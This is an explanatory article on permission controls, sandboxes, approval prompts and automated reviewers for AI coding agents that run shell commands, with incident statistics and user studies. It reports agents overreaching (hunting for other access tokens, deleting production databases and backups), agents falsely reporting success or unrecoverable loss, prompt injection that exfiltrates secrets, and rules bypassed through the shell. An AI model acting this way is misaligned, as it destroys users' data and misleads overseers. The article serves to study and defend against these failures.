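# Permissions and human oversight for AI agents in a user's shell

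## What an AI agent in a shell can do

A coding agent is an AI system that does work on a person's computer, mostly software development, by choosing actions and reading the results. Two well-known ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, run in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. A user types a request in ordinary English, such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent searches the project, edits files, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. It acts with the user's rights on the machine, and one session can involve hundreds of actions. Somebody therefore has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking, which need the user's approval and which the software should refuse. The product's permission system enforces those decisions.

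### The shell and the user's privileges

The shell is the program that runs typed commands. When a user types `rm notes.txt`, the shell starts a program named `rm`, which requests the deletion from the operating system. The operating system checks whether the user's account may delete the file. It does not check whether a person or a program wrote the command, so an agent running on the user's account has the same permission to delete the file as the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists "any command you could run" among the things the agent can access.

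An agent running with the user's privileges can reach more than source code. Programmers keep keys and passwords in ordinary files. SSH keys, which log in to other machines, are in `~/.ssh`, credentials for Amazon's cloud are in `~/.aws/credentials`, and a project's own passwords are in `.env`. The user's programs need to read these files, so by default any command the user starts can read them too. A stolen key can do more damage than a deleted file because it can give access to systems beyond the laptop, such as shared code servers, databases and cloud accounts. A command with network access can also send the key to a stranger, which is one reason Anthropic gives for limiting network access as well as file access.

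Most of this can happen without appearing on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that runs `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program, on a project that relies on malicious third-party code. That code's build script reads the user's SSH key and changes the shell's configuration, but a user asked to approve the command sees only `cargo build`. The paper also collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files.

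### One pass through the agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, who compared the source code of eleven coding agents, define an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. The harness turns the model's text into actions by running a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out that loop for Codex. With the permission check that comes before execution, one pass goes like this:

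1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with its instructions, a description of the available tools and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder.
2. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, a structured request for one action. In Bolin's example the call names the `shell` tool, the command `cat README.md` (print this file) and the folder to run it in.
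3. The harness checks the call against the permissions in force. It runs the call, puts a question to the user or refuses.
4. If the call passes, the harness executes it.
5. The harness adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again, so that the next choice can take the result into account.

Anthropic describes an agent handling a user's one-sentence request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", in four passes. The agent first runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads the two relevant files, then edits one and reruns the tests, and finally reports success.

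The model has no part in step 3. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the rules. If a user writes "never push to the server" in the project's instruction file, that changes what the model tries but not what the harness allows. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls an instruction in a project file "a preference" and a permission rule "a control".

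A refusal does not end the loop. The harness returns it to the model as the result of the call, and the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, according to Anthropic. The new approach may be safer, or it may be another way to achieve the same effect. In Claude Code, a user can press Escape to cancel a running command, but only if they are watching the session.

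### Built-in tools and shell commands

The usefulness of the check in step 3 depends on the kind of tool. Built-in tools each do one fixed job, such as reading a file, replacing text or searching for a word. The harness contains the code for that job, so it can determine beforehand which file the call involves and what will happen to it. It can block every read of `.env`. It can also save a copy of a file before an edit, as Claude Code does, so that the user can undo the edit.

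The shell tool instead passes a line of text to the shell, which starts whatever programs the line names. The harness can check the text beforehand and the output afterwards, but what happens in between depends on programs that the harness's developers did not write. `npm test` runs whatever script the project has defined as "test". `python tidy.py` runs whatever code is in `tidy.py`, which the agent may have written a minute earlier. As Zhong and colleagues point out, different commands can have the same effect, and one command can have different effects depending on its arguments and context.

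A rule that fully restricts an agent's built-in tools may therefore not restrict its shell commands. Some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered concern agents that could not read a file with the built-in tool but could print it with `cat`. Claude Code now applies its rules against reading a file to shell commands it recognises, including `cat`, but Anthropic warns that the rules do not apply to a Python script that opens the file itself. According to Anthropic's glossary, rewinding, Claude Code's form of undo, does not reverse a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file.

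A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. Claude Code's sandbox limits what shell commands can reach but does not govern the built-in tool for reading files, according to the University of Vermont's notes on the product. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to outside services), so those tools have to enforce their own limits.

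Programmers want agents that can compile, test and install software. Agents do these jobs through the shell, so removing it would be simpler but would make them less useful. They can more easily do without their built-in tools. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest system in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, has about 100 lines of code and the shell as its only tool. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. These scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so they show only that an agent can do a lot with a shell alone.

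### Three questions about every command

A command's effects can differ from what its text suggests, so it helps to ask separately whether the agent may try the command, what the command can access once it runs, and who decides.

A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions teaches the first two as "When must it ask?" and "What can it touch?", and OpenAI and Anthropic both separate them in their products. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that in Codex, the sandbox sets the technical boundaries and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* makes the same distinction for Claude Code. The `cargo build` case shows why both controls are needed. The user wants the project built, so it makes sense to try the command, but only a limit on what it can touch would keep the build script away from the SSH key.

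The split between approval prompts and the sandbox also matters to anyone who turns the controls off. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag affects only the approval prompts, since the sandbox is a separate setting. In OpenAI's Codex, "full access" removes both the prompts and the sandbox. Both modes are called bypass or "YOLO" mode, so a user who switches products could easily misjudge which controls are still in place.

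Either the user or another model can decide whether an agent's action goes ahead. In the manual mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the user approves most edits, shell commands and network access. In its auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal. According to OpenAI, Codex has a setting that sends approval requests either to the user, which is the default, or to a reviewing agent.

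The controls themselves are few:

- An approval prompt halts the agent until the user allows or refuses an action.
- A standing rule allows, asks about or denies every action that matches a stored pattern.
- A sandbox makes the operating system limit which files and network addresses a command, and any program it starts, can reach.
- Undo restores files from copies that the harness saved before the agent changed them.
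- An automated reviewer is a second model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place.
- The model's own restraint is its tendency to ask, to stop and to keep to the task, which nothing outside the model enforces.

A permission mode is a named setting that determines which actions the agent can run without asking the user for approval. In a company, an administrator can impose managed settings, which users cannot override.

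### "Clean up old branches"

Most programmers use Git to keep the versions of a project, and a branch is a named line of work within the project. Programmers have branches on their own machines, and a team keeps others on a shared server, which may also hold colleagues' unfinished work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete those.

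The request leaves unclear how old a branch must be to count as old, and whether the user means the local branches or the server's. Asking the user would settle both. Only the model can ask at this point, because the harness has no command to check yet. A line in the project's instruction file about never deleting shared branches could also guide the model here, as a preference.

The agent then lists the branches. This changes nothing, and Claude Code runs read-only Git commands without a prompt, so there is little reason for the harness to intervene. When the list is added to the model's context, auto mode scans it for planted instructions. The model then chooses a pattern, such as every branch whose name starts with `feature/`. The task goes wrong at this step, where the harness again has nothing to check.

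Most of the controls apply to the tool call that follows. Git deletes a branch on a server with `git push`, the same command that uploads work, so the command might be `git push origin --delete feature/login`. A standing rule against `git branch -D`, which deletes local branches, would not block it. A sample rule in Anthropic's permissions guide denies commands that begin with `git push`, so it would block this one along with every ordinary upload. An approval prompt would show the command to the user, who would have to notice `--delete` and know whose branches these are. An automated reviewer would compare the command with the request, and Anthropic says its own reviewer would block it.

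If the call passes, the sandbox is the next limit. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default when it runs locally, so the push could not reach the server. But a team that regularly uploads its work may well have put the server on the list of permitted addresses. Claude Code's network filter checks the server's name and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it would let a deletion through as it does an upload. The server would then receive a valid command with the user's valid credentials.

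After that, the team can only try to repair the damage. Claude Code saves copies of files on the user's machine, but Anthropic states that the tool cannot checkpoint actions on remote systems. The team may be able to rebuild the branch if a colleague has a copy. Logs help establish what happened. OpenAI, for example, uses its Codex logs to trace an odd event back through the original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions.

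### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons, and the branch case sits near the border between the first two.

The first is overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behavior. The agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one logged case, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. Anthropic considers overreach hard to catch because the action looks like sensible problem-solving but goes beyond what the user authorized.

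An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. It might take a shared database for a test copy, or a colleague's branch for its own. Smaller mistakes can do more damage. Zhong and colleagues cite an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because `~` stands for that directory in a shell unless the command marks it as literal text.

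In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a web page might contain a sentence telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and download and run a script. The model receives that sentence in the same stream of text as the user's request and may follow it.

The last reason is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent might, for example, switch off logging so that nobody can trace what it does next. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing such models in practice. However, it was describing its own models, at a time when the reviewer in auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it has released newer models since.

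Anthropic's answer to all four causes is to block the action. The cause makes little difference to a check outside the model, but it greatly affects whether the model will restrain itself. A model that is unsure which branches the user meant can stop and ask. A model that has been taken over by an injected instruction, or that has a goal of its own, has no such reason to stop, so the only remaining controls are those applied from outside by the harness, the operating system or a person.

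## What goes wrong when agents run commands

Much of the public evidence about damage done by coding agents comes from users' complaints. Zhong and colleagues, whose paper supplied the `cargo build` example, collected 290 such reports from February 2024 to March 2026. For each report, they recorded what had allowed the problem to happen. Where there was damage or a working attack, they also recorded what the agent did, how far the effects reached and whether anyone could undo them.

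### Where the reports come from

Of the reports, 205 came from GitHub, where many programmers share code and report bugs. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, followed by Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent (37), Google's Gemini (32) and Microsoft's Copilot (28). The remaining 35 involve eight other products. Zhong and colleagues excluded cases where the agent did something destructive that the user had asked for, and kept only the earliest report of each event.

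They then sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed damage, 49 exploits, in which somebody demonstrated an attack on the agent, and 83 weaknesses, or flaws with no demonstrated effect. The full list includes a request for warning labels on destructive commands and a complaint that Codex on Windows asks about every shell command, so the total overstates the number of damaging incidents. Most of the reports are users' own posts, so "confirmed" will rarely mean that an outsider examined the disk.

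*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of failures by AI agents of all kinds, makes the same distinction between demonstrated failures and documented harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. The registry codes this case as "demonstrated" because nobody documented harm to a customer.

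The 158 incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, because people report only the failures they notice and don't report successful runs. For products with millions of users, 158 incidents in two years would be a tiny number if the list were complete, but it certainly isn't. The counts for each product can't be used to rank the products by safety either. Claude Code may have more reports than Copilot because it is more dangerous, because people use it for riskier work, or because its users are more inclined to post on GitHub.

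A few events may also appear more than once. Two entries describe Google's Antigravity agent wiping a D: drive with the same command. One cites a Reddit post and the other a security blog, but they look like the same event. Two others, numbered consecutively in GitHub's tracker, both describe Copilot repeatedly deleting a user's whole codebase, and one person may have filed both.

### What happened to the files

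The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits. For each question, Zhong and colleagues excluded reports that lacked an answer, so the percentages below have different denominators.

Overwriting was the most common kind of harm, at 44%. Agents replaced working code with placeholders, emptied files or filled them with invented data. One agent, Cline, erased all the other credentials in a project's `.env` file when it wrote a single variable there. Deletion made up 39% and leaked secrets 17%. About a quarter of the 207 cases are demonstrations, and security researchers like to demonstrate leaks, so the share of leaks among real losses may be lower than 17%. It may also be higher, because users often see no sign that a key has been copied.

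In 42% of cases the damage reached outside the project folder, to system files (16%), the user's home directory (13%) or secrets (13%). The worst cases tend to come from this group. In one, Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general computer work, copied documents and then deleted the originals. The files were iCloud stubs, empty placeholders for documents kept on Apple's servers, so the copies were empty too and the user lost 110 legal documents. Each step would have looked reasonable to somebody who didn't know about the stubs.

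The other 58% of cases stayed inside the project, the one place where a coding agent must be able to write. Git protects much of a project, but only the work the programmer has committed (saved as a version). One user asked Claude Code to run a test and lost a day's uncommitted work when the agent ran Git commands that replaced the files.

Users can't count on the agent to tell them about the damage. In the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases. In 21% it recognised the damage and apologised but could not repair it. In 11% it gave a false account, such as made-up test results or invented recovery steps. Copilot, for instance, emptied a file and then claimed that no problems had occurred. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, although such reports can show only that the statements were false.

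Most users (83%) noticed the damage at once. Another 10% found it later, and in 8% of cases the attack was designed to be invisible. Self-selection probably distorts these figures more than any others in the study, because users can't report damage they never notice.

Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% could not be fully undone, with permanent loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 31% were trivial to reverse, for example with one Git command, and 29% took some effort, such as finding a backup. Leaks are hard to place on this scale because the owner of a leaked key can cancel it and issue a new one, but whoever read the old key may already have used it.

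### The model, the harness and the user

One of the reports concerns Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal. While the agent was installing packages for a project, the user clicked "allow always" on an approval prompt. The agent then deleted the contents of the user's home directory, including documents and downloads, using `rm -rf`, which removes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. It would be hard to name a single cause, because the model generated a terrible command, the harness didn't block it, and the user had given a broader permission than the job needed.

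Zhong and colleagues therefore let their causes overlap. They trace 168 of the 290 reports to the model, 218 to the harness and 105 to the user, which adds up to 491, or about 1.7 causes per report. (An earlier version of the paper put the harness at 226.)

The model usually contributes by taking a wrong action. A user asked Claude Code to reorganise some folders and archive whatever did not fit a category, and it deleted years of teaching materials instead. In other reports, the model ignored an explicit instruction or followed one from someone other than the user. In a demonstration of prompt injection, a malicious web page led Gemini, running in Antigravity, to read the passwords in a project's `.env` file and send them to an address the attacker controlled.

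The clearest case of a harness failure is a Cursor user's loss of more than 350 GB from a D: drive. The user had turned on protections against deleting files and against touching files outside the project, but neither stopped the agent from sending the shell a Windows deletion command with faulty quotation marks. The earlier version of the paper counts 77 reports with this gap in protection between built-in tools and the shell, and attributes 65% of all damage to shell commands. It also counts 55 reports in which an agent or attacker got around a rule, 41 in which the sandbox was missing or failed, and 22 in which the harness had no record of changes to restore from.

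The harness's total of 218, against 168 for the model, is weak evidence that harnesses are more to blame, even if the count is right. Everything an agent does passes through its harness, so with hindsight one can nearly always describe a rule that would have prevented the damage. The largest category, with 130 reports, is broad, covering permissions that were too loose for the task, too strict for it or absent. Zhong and colleagues also built a filesystem to address the faults they describe, so they had a reason to look for faults below the level of the model.

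In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without approval, often by choosing a bypass mode. One Cursor user in YOLO mode asked the agent to move a web project to a different framework and reported that it deleted everything on the computer, including Cursor. In 31 reports, the harness asked for approval, but the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the command. Approval can also fail when the command is easy to understand. One Claude Code user repeatedly approved the deletion of configuration files without reading the prompts.

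Bypass mode is very likely dangerous, but the 80 reports can't show how much risk it adds. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of them. If only 5% of all sessions ran that way, this would suggest a large extra risk, but if 28% did, it would suggest none. The study doesn't report that share, and users in bypass mode may also give their agents different work.

### A wiped drive and two deleted databases

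The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes how Tassos M, a Greek photographer, was using Antigravity to write a program for sorting his pictures. According to Windows Central, he needed to clear a server's cache before restarting it, and he asked the agent to do so. The AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* gives the command that ran as `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D: drive in Windows. The `/q` suppresses Windows' own confirmation prompt. The files did not go to the Recycle Bin.

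Antigravity was in Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without user input. Tassos accepted part of the blame for using that mode, but argued that Google was also to blame for building a tool with no guard against such an obviously dangerous command. He could not recover the files, though he had most of them on another drive. Google told The Register that it was aware of the report and was investigating, but did not confirm the details.

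An approval prompt would at least have shown Tassos the path `d:\`, but it might not have saved the drive. He was not a developer and knew only a little web programming, so he might well have approved a command that he thought was clearing a cache.

The permission setting is less clear in the case of Replit, an online service for building software with an agent. In July 2025 its agent reportedly deleted a customer's production database, the live one the business runs on, during a code freeze. The customer had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Adversa AI, a security vendor, identifies the customer as SaaStr and says the database held more than 1,200 records of executives and 1,190 of companies. Since the agent could break the freeze, the freeze was evidently an instruction to the model and did not block its commands. The agent also said the database could not be restored, but the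 customer tried a rollback and it worked.

The damage was worse at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent was trying to fix a credentials problem it had met while working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it used an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad rights over the company's systems at Railway. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so deleting the volume deleted both.

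Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, complained mainly that Railway had no check on such a request. "No confirmation step. No 'type DELETE to confirm,'" he wrote, as quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). It is unclear which permission mode Cursor was in, so the case isn't evidence against any particular setting. But it does show that a setting on the user's machine may do little to protect another machine once the agent holds a powerful key to it.

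The press gave a lot of attention to the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken and said that it had guessed instead of checking. The confession is better treated as more text from the model, written after the event in reply to an angry customer. It is plausible where it matches the facts about the token and the storage volume, but it can't establish why the model acted as it did. Business Today nevertheless took it as a detailed analysis of what went wrong.

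Accounts of the recovery also differ. Techzine reported that the newest usable backup was months old and that some data could not be fully recovered. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a weaker source, reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, so the loss may not have been permanent. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a similar accident involving Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club. Claude Code deleted his production database after trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake, and Amazon's cloud service restored the data within about a day.

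Newer models still make such mistakes. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Old file-handling faults also recur. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged mass deletion by Claude Code, which SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. If a program follows a junction while deleting, it empties the folder the junction points to. Zhong and colleagues' list already included a Claude Code user who lost Windows profile folders this way.

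## Approval prompts and how well people judge them

An approval prompt prevents damage only if the user reads it and can tell whether the command is dangerous. The Claude Code user who kept approving the deletion of configuration files had stopped reading the prompts, and Tassos might not have understood the command that wiped his drive.

### What a prompt shows and what it hides

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 academic papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026, and found that 15 of the products ask users to approve actions while the agent works. Designers of these products must decide what needs the user's approval, when to ask, which answers to offer and how much to tell the user first.

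Most of the products ask for approval of one command or call at a time. Claude Code prints the text of the shell command in manual mode, and for file edits it shows a diff, which marks the lines that will change. Manus, a general-purpose agent, shows by default little more than a request to allow the action. Devin, a coding agent that takes on whole tasks, asks the user to approve a plan at the start and the finished code at the end. Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative displays go with the less common kinds of approval. Users can see what will change from a diff or a plan, but shell commands, which make up much of what they approve each day, usually appear as a line of raw text.

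A command's text often hides its effects, as with `cargo build`. Another example from Zhong and colleagues is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but to judge it the user would have to open the script and anything it loads. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs the command first and records what it does. The approver sees that record next to the raw command, and the system keeps the result if the approver allows it. The approver is a language model, so this design provides no evidence that people would judge better with such a record.

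A prompt can also omit the earlier steps that led to the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. Some steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the user would need to know what went into the file to refuse for the right reason.

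Designers can also reduce the number of prompts. Codex runs commands inside its sandbox without approval and prompts the user when a command needs to go beyond it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system whose developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always triggers a prompt, and scrolling never does. For unclear cases, such as clicking a button, a model determines whether to prompt the user. Most shell commands would probably be unclear cases, since the same program can read a file or destroy it depending on its arguments.

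Wang and colleagues favour asking the user only about actions that a system rates as risky. They cite RTBAS, a research design that works this way, which prevented every targeted attack in its own tests while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%. None of the 21 products had adopted it. They also state in their survey that no deployed product trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That claim no longer fits Claude Code very well, because its auto mode sends ordinary decisions to a reviewing model and asks the user mainly when the agent gets stuck.

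### Approving once, for a session or permanently

A one-time approval covers only the command on the screen. If the agent tries to run the same tests ten minutes later, the user gets the same question. A session approval, which Copilot's terminal version offers, lasts until the session ends. A permanent approval, with a label such as "always allow", stores a rule that the harness also applies in later sessions.

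A mistaken approval can do more harm the longer it lasts. Misjudging a one-time prompt lets one bad command through, but clicking "always allow" also approves commands that the agent hasn't written yet, with no further prompt to give the user a chance to reconsider. The Gemini CLI user who lost a home directory had clicked "allow always" while the agent was installing packages.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that permanent approval is the most common way for products to reduce the number of prompts, and they consider it the worst for long-term security. Each permanent approval adds to what the agent may do, and normal use never removes anything. Of the 21 products, they credit only OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Cursor's administrator policy with real support for narrowing permissions again. Claude Code users can remove a rule by editing a settings file, but Wang and colleagues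 say that people rarely narrow permissions once they have widened them. They give no count, but this is plausible because an unused permission causes no inconvenience.

An approval also doesn't always show what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Some interviewees approved prompts because they were in a hurry or had seen too many similar ones. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn product designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. The warning is most important for systems that learn from a user's past decisions. One of these, AutoPermissions, predicted people's decisions about access to their data with 85% accuracy. If such a system learns from people who approve prompts without reading them, improving its accuracy will only make it better at reproducing their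 careless approvals.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% and reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate for prompts to approval fatigue. It says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

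The approval rate can't establish this by itself, because it depends on the commands as well as on the user. Suppose a share *d* of prompts is dangerous, and the user has a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*. The user then approves

(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d* × *m*

of all prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect judge (*m* = 0, *f* = 0) approves 99.9% of them. Somebody who clicks "yes" without looking approves 100%. The two users offer completely different protection, but their approval rates are almost the same.

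Claude Code users refuse more often than this perfect judge would. Nobody has published the true share of dangerous prompts, but it is probably well below 3%, so many refusals must concern commands that were harmless but unwanted, such as installing a library the user doesn't like. At least some users must therefore be reading some of the prompts.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or the newer models may propose fewer commands that deserve a refusal. The mix of users may also have changed, since people who dislike prompts can leave manual mode. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

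The rejected plans are better evidence, because they show that users don't approve everything. But plans come up less often than commands, are written in ordinary English, and concern what the user wants built, on which the user is the authority. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one. So the 39% shows that people can judge an agent's proposals when the proposals are few and readable, but it doesn't mean that a careful user would refuse anything like 39% of commands.

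### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring how closely people attend to approval prompts requires showing them a command known to be dangerous and seeing what they do. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers approved or refused commands in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

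The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
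| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the commands that the reviewer missed. If either a tester or the reviewer could veto a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the reviewer alone. Some commands were apparently hard for both. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

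Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is probably due to approval fatigue. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts, or they may not have recognised the danger.

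The decline also calls for some caution, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it appeared late mostly for people who got through a lot of prompts, the late group may have contained more people who were already fast clickers.

The 13.6% figure may not carry over to ordinary work. Anthropic published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. More importantly, the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing on the machine to lose. Approving a command that wipes a folder can be reasonable in a disposable environment. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. A programmer working on the laptop that holds the company's keys might well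 do better than the testers did.

However, a gap this large is hard to explain away entirely. Even if having something at stake tripled the detection rate, people would catch about 41% of the commands, less than half of the reviewer's 89%. Knowing they were being evaluated should, if anything, have made the testers more careful, though some may have assumed that a study would not expose them to anything harmful.

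The published result for the reviewer also has gaps. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for people or the reviewer in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic also doesn't list the commands or say how many different ones it used. If it used only a few, the 89% could change a good deal with a different list. The experimenters also put the dangerous command into a session where it presumably had nothing to do with the task. A model that compares each command with the user's request can catch that mismatch more easily than overreach, where the command looks like a sensible next step. So the experiment is strong evidence that people miss obviously dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about how well a reviewer handles subtle ones.

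### How much the rarity of danger matters

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions were overreach. Participants who had to decide about every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

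Three differences could each account for part of the gap. The most obvious is that Yan's participants met an unwanted action in more than a third of their decisions, while Anthropic's testers met one in a whole session, so Yan's participants had more reason to keep checking. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain words, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved, and almost anybody can judge whether an agent should read their bank transactions. Finally, Yan's participants had just answered questions about which actions they would want an agent to take, which may have put them on their guard.

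The study by Hossain and colleagues helps to separate them. In it, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, 6 of them unsafe, in tasks involving email, documents and purchasing. Everyone faced the same share of unsafe requests, but four groups of 20 saw different prompts. The group that saw a conventional prompt, a short description of the action, approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The last group saw the same facts as the log, arranged to show the combined effect of the steps, and approved 24.2%.

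| Study | What people saw | How often something was wrong | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A shell command | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | A plain description with details | 7 actions in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description | 6 requests in 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The action, the restriction and the combined effect | 6 requests in 12 | 75.8% |

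The rarity of unsafe requests can't fully explain why people miss them, because the volunteers with the conventional prompt saw unsafe requests more often than Yan's participants did and still blocked a smaller share of them. Two thirds of the unsafe requests these volunteers saw could be recognised only from earlier steps, which the prompt didn't show. The share of requests that were unsafe stayed the same throughout the study, but the share of those that people blocked rose from 45% to 76% when they had better information.

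The result is exploratory, and the unpaid volunteers were not judging shell commands. The difference between the last two groups could also be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8. The improvement over the conventional prompt is much larger, but the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At 100 prompts a day, that would be 55 minutes of reading instead of 27, and few programmers would put up with it. People also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

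None of these studies properly tested the effect of rarity by varying how often danger came up while keeping the prompts the same. Anthropic's experiment comes closest, and the decline it found suggests that a long run of harmless prompts makes people worse at judging prompts.

Earlier research on security warnings points the same way. The studies that Salerno and colleagues review find that people who repeatedly see the same security warning show habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Hossain and colleagues cite work showing that people accept consent dialogs more readily when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Wang and colleagues give a popular statistic that deserves less trust, that users click through more than 90% of browsers' warnings about insecure connections without reading them. The source they cite for it is a qualitative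 study of security analysts and their alarms.

Apart from habituation, people may stop reading prompts because it takes too long. Suppose again that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, and that judging each one properly takes 15 seconds. A user would then spend more than four hours reading for every dangerous command found. Somebody with good backups might sensibly choose not to. People may also assume that the agent knows what it is doing, a tendency that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias and lists as one limit on human oversight. Removing most of the harmless prompts would reduce the reading time per dangerous command, but training users to pay attention would not.

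*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every needless question uses up attention that the user will need for the dangerous action. It compares a system that asks about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred, which most people would call safer. Its evidence comes from modelling, with no human subjects. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also simulates tired users and finds that the best policy for when to ask depends on the assumptions about fatigue. Fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. If a product halved its prompts by skipping risky commands as often as safe ones, its users would be less tired but no better protected.

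### What practitioners look for
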